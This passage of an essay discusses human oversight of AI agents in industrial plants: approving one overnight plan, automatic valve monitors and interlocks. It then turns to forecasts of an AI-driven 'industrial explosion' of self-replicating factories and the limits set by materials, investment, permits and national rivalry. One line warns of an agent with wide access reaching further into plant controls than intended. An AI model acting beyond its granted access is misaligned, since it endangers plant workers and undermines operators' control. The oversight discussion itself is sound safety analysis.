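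The habit will probably spread unevenly. Maintenance planning, scheduling and engineering software resemble the office work that agents already do, and there is often time to correct mistakes. Interlocks are likely to change last, since they are simple and cheap compared with the accidents they prevent, and an AI would add little. The risk is that an agent with wide access on the upper levels can reach further down than anyone intended, like the maintenance program in the earlier chemical plant example.

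Operators could apply a lesson from the software data by asking a person to approve one plan for the whole night's production, then interrupting them only if something unusual happens. That person will probably check more carefully than one who has to approve 300 valve movements. A separate automatic system can monitor the valves, as one did at Google, and an interlock can protect the plant if both the person and the automatic system are wrong.

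### Factories that build factories

Every factory that an AI might run so far exists because people decided to build it. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could eventually speed up factory construction. They expect three stages. AI would first direct human workers, making them much more productive. Robots would then replace the workers, and factories could produce the robots and machines for more factories. In the last stage, tiny machines would build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories using present-day physical technology could double in number about once a year.

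In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses data on US industry to reach a similar figure. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses the case for much faster growth, with output doubling every week.

The basic arithmetic is simple. Let *K* be the value of all the factories and machines in this system. Each year they produce new factories and machines worth *gK*, while a share δ of the old ones wears out. At the end of the year, the system is worth

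*K* + *gK* − δ*K* = (1 + *g* − δ)*K*.

If *g* is 1.1 and δ is 0.1, it has doubled. This doesn't happen in today's economy, partly because much of what industry makes goes to consumers and partly because new machines need workers, whose number grows slowly. Robots that could do all the work would end the shortage of workers. Ten yearly doublings would turn today's 4.7 million industrial robots into about 4.8 billion.

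Raw materials could stop this much sooner. Suppose robot production uses 1% of the world's copper and doubles every year, while the copper supply doubles only every ten years. After about seven and a half years, robot production would need all of it. A new copper mine often takes more than a decade to open. AI might find substitutes or better ways to mine, but a factory complex can grow only as fast as its scarcest essential input, which might be transformers, machine tools or electricity.

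Expansion also has commercial limits. Investors would have to pay for the first factories before they earned anything, and GM's experience suggests that they could lose a lot of money on robots that don't work. If output doubled every year, prices would fall unless demand kept up, and owners might stop expanding long before they ran out of copper. Every new site also needs land, permits and a grid connection, so officials would have many chances to refuse.

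Those chances matter less if governments want the growth. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in such an expansion, and whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. If industry doubled every year, a country that held back for three years would end up with an eighth of its rival's capacity. Its leaders would then see permits for a robot factory as a question of national survival. Comparing savings with accident costs, which restrains a chemical company, would no longer decide whether the factory was approved.
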